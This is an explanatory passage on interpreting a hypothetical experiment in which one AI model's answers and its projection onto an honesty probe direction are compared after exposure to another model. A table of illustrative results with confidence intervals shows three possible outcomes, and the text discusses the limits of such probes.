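Suppose the team has built a direction for honesty in A and given one copy mild instructions to favour tact. That copy's answers fall by ten points and its projection onto that direction by 0.50. If the two fall in proportion, the three-point margin for answers corresponds to 0.15 on the projection. The table shows three possible results, with 90 per cent confidence intervals, for a comparison between the copy that met B and a copy that read matched text.

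| Result | Change in answers (points) | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|
| Both flat | −0.3 (−2.6 to 2.0) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Only the projection shifted | −0.3 (−2.6 to 2.0) | −0.30 (−0.35 to −0.25) |
| Only the answers shifted | −10.0 (−12.3 to −7.7) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |

When neither A's answers nor its projection shifts, the team can say that B did not change the answers by as much as three points or the projection by as much as 0.15. The projection adds evidence because it responded to the mild instructions and could have shown a shift that did not appear in the answers. The team can't say that nothing inside A changed, because one direction covers a tiny part of a model's activity.

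If the projection shifts but A's answers don't, B's values affected A's internal state more than the matched text did, but this doesn't yet show that A's disposition has changed. Under the mild instructions, a shift of 0.30 came with a six-point fall in the score, but here the answers did not change. A's score is 70 per cent, well below the ceiling, and it has no assigned persona that could hold its answers in place, so the shift more likely reflects what A has read about kindness. The team can check whether the shift affects A's choices by testing it on new dilemmas, in other formats, and with the transcript removed but any memory kept. If its choices change in these tests, A's disposition has changed. If they stay within the margin, the team can claim a stalemate in those choices and should report the internal shift alongside it.

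When A's answers shift but the projection stays flat, B has still changed A's expressed stance. The flat projection doesn't show that the change is superficial. The team built the direction from replies that followed instructions, so it may track obedience to an instruction about honesty and miss a change caused by B's arguments. The direction may also come from the wrong layer or respond only to increases. The team could test the probe on dilemmas where a different partner is known to persuade A and check whether the projection moves with the answers. If it doesn't, the flat projections in the first row also lose their value as evidence.
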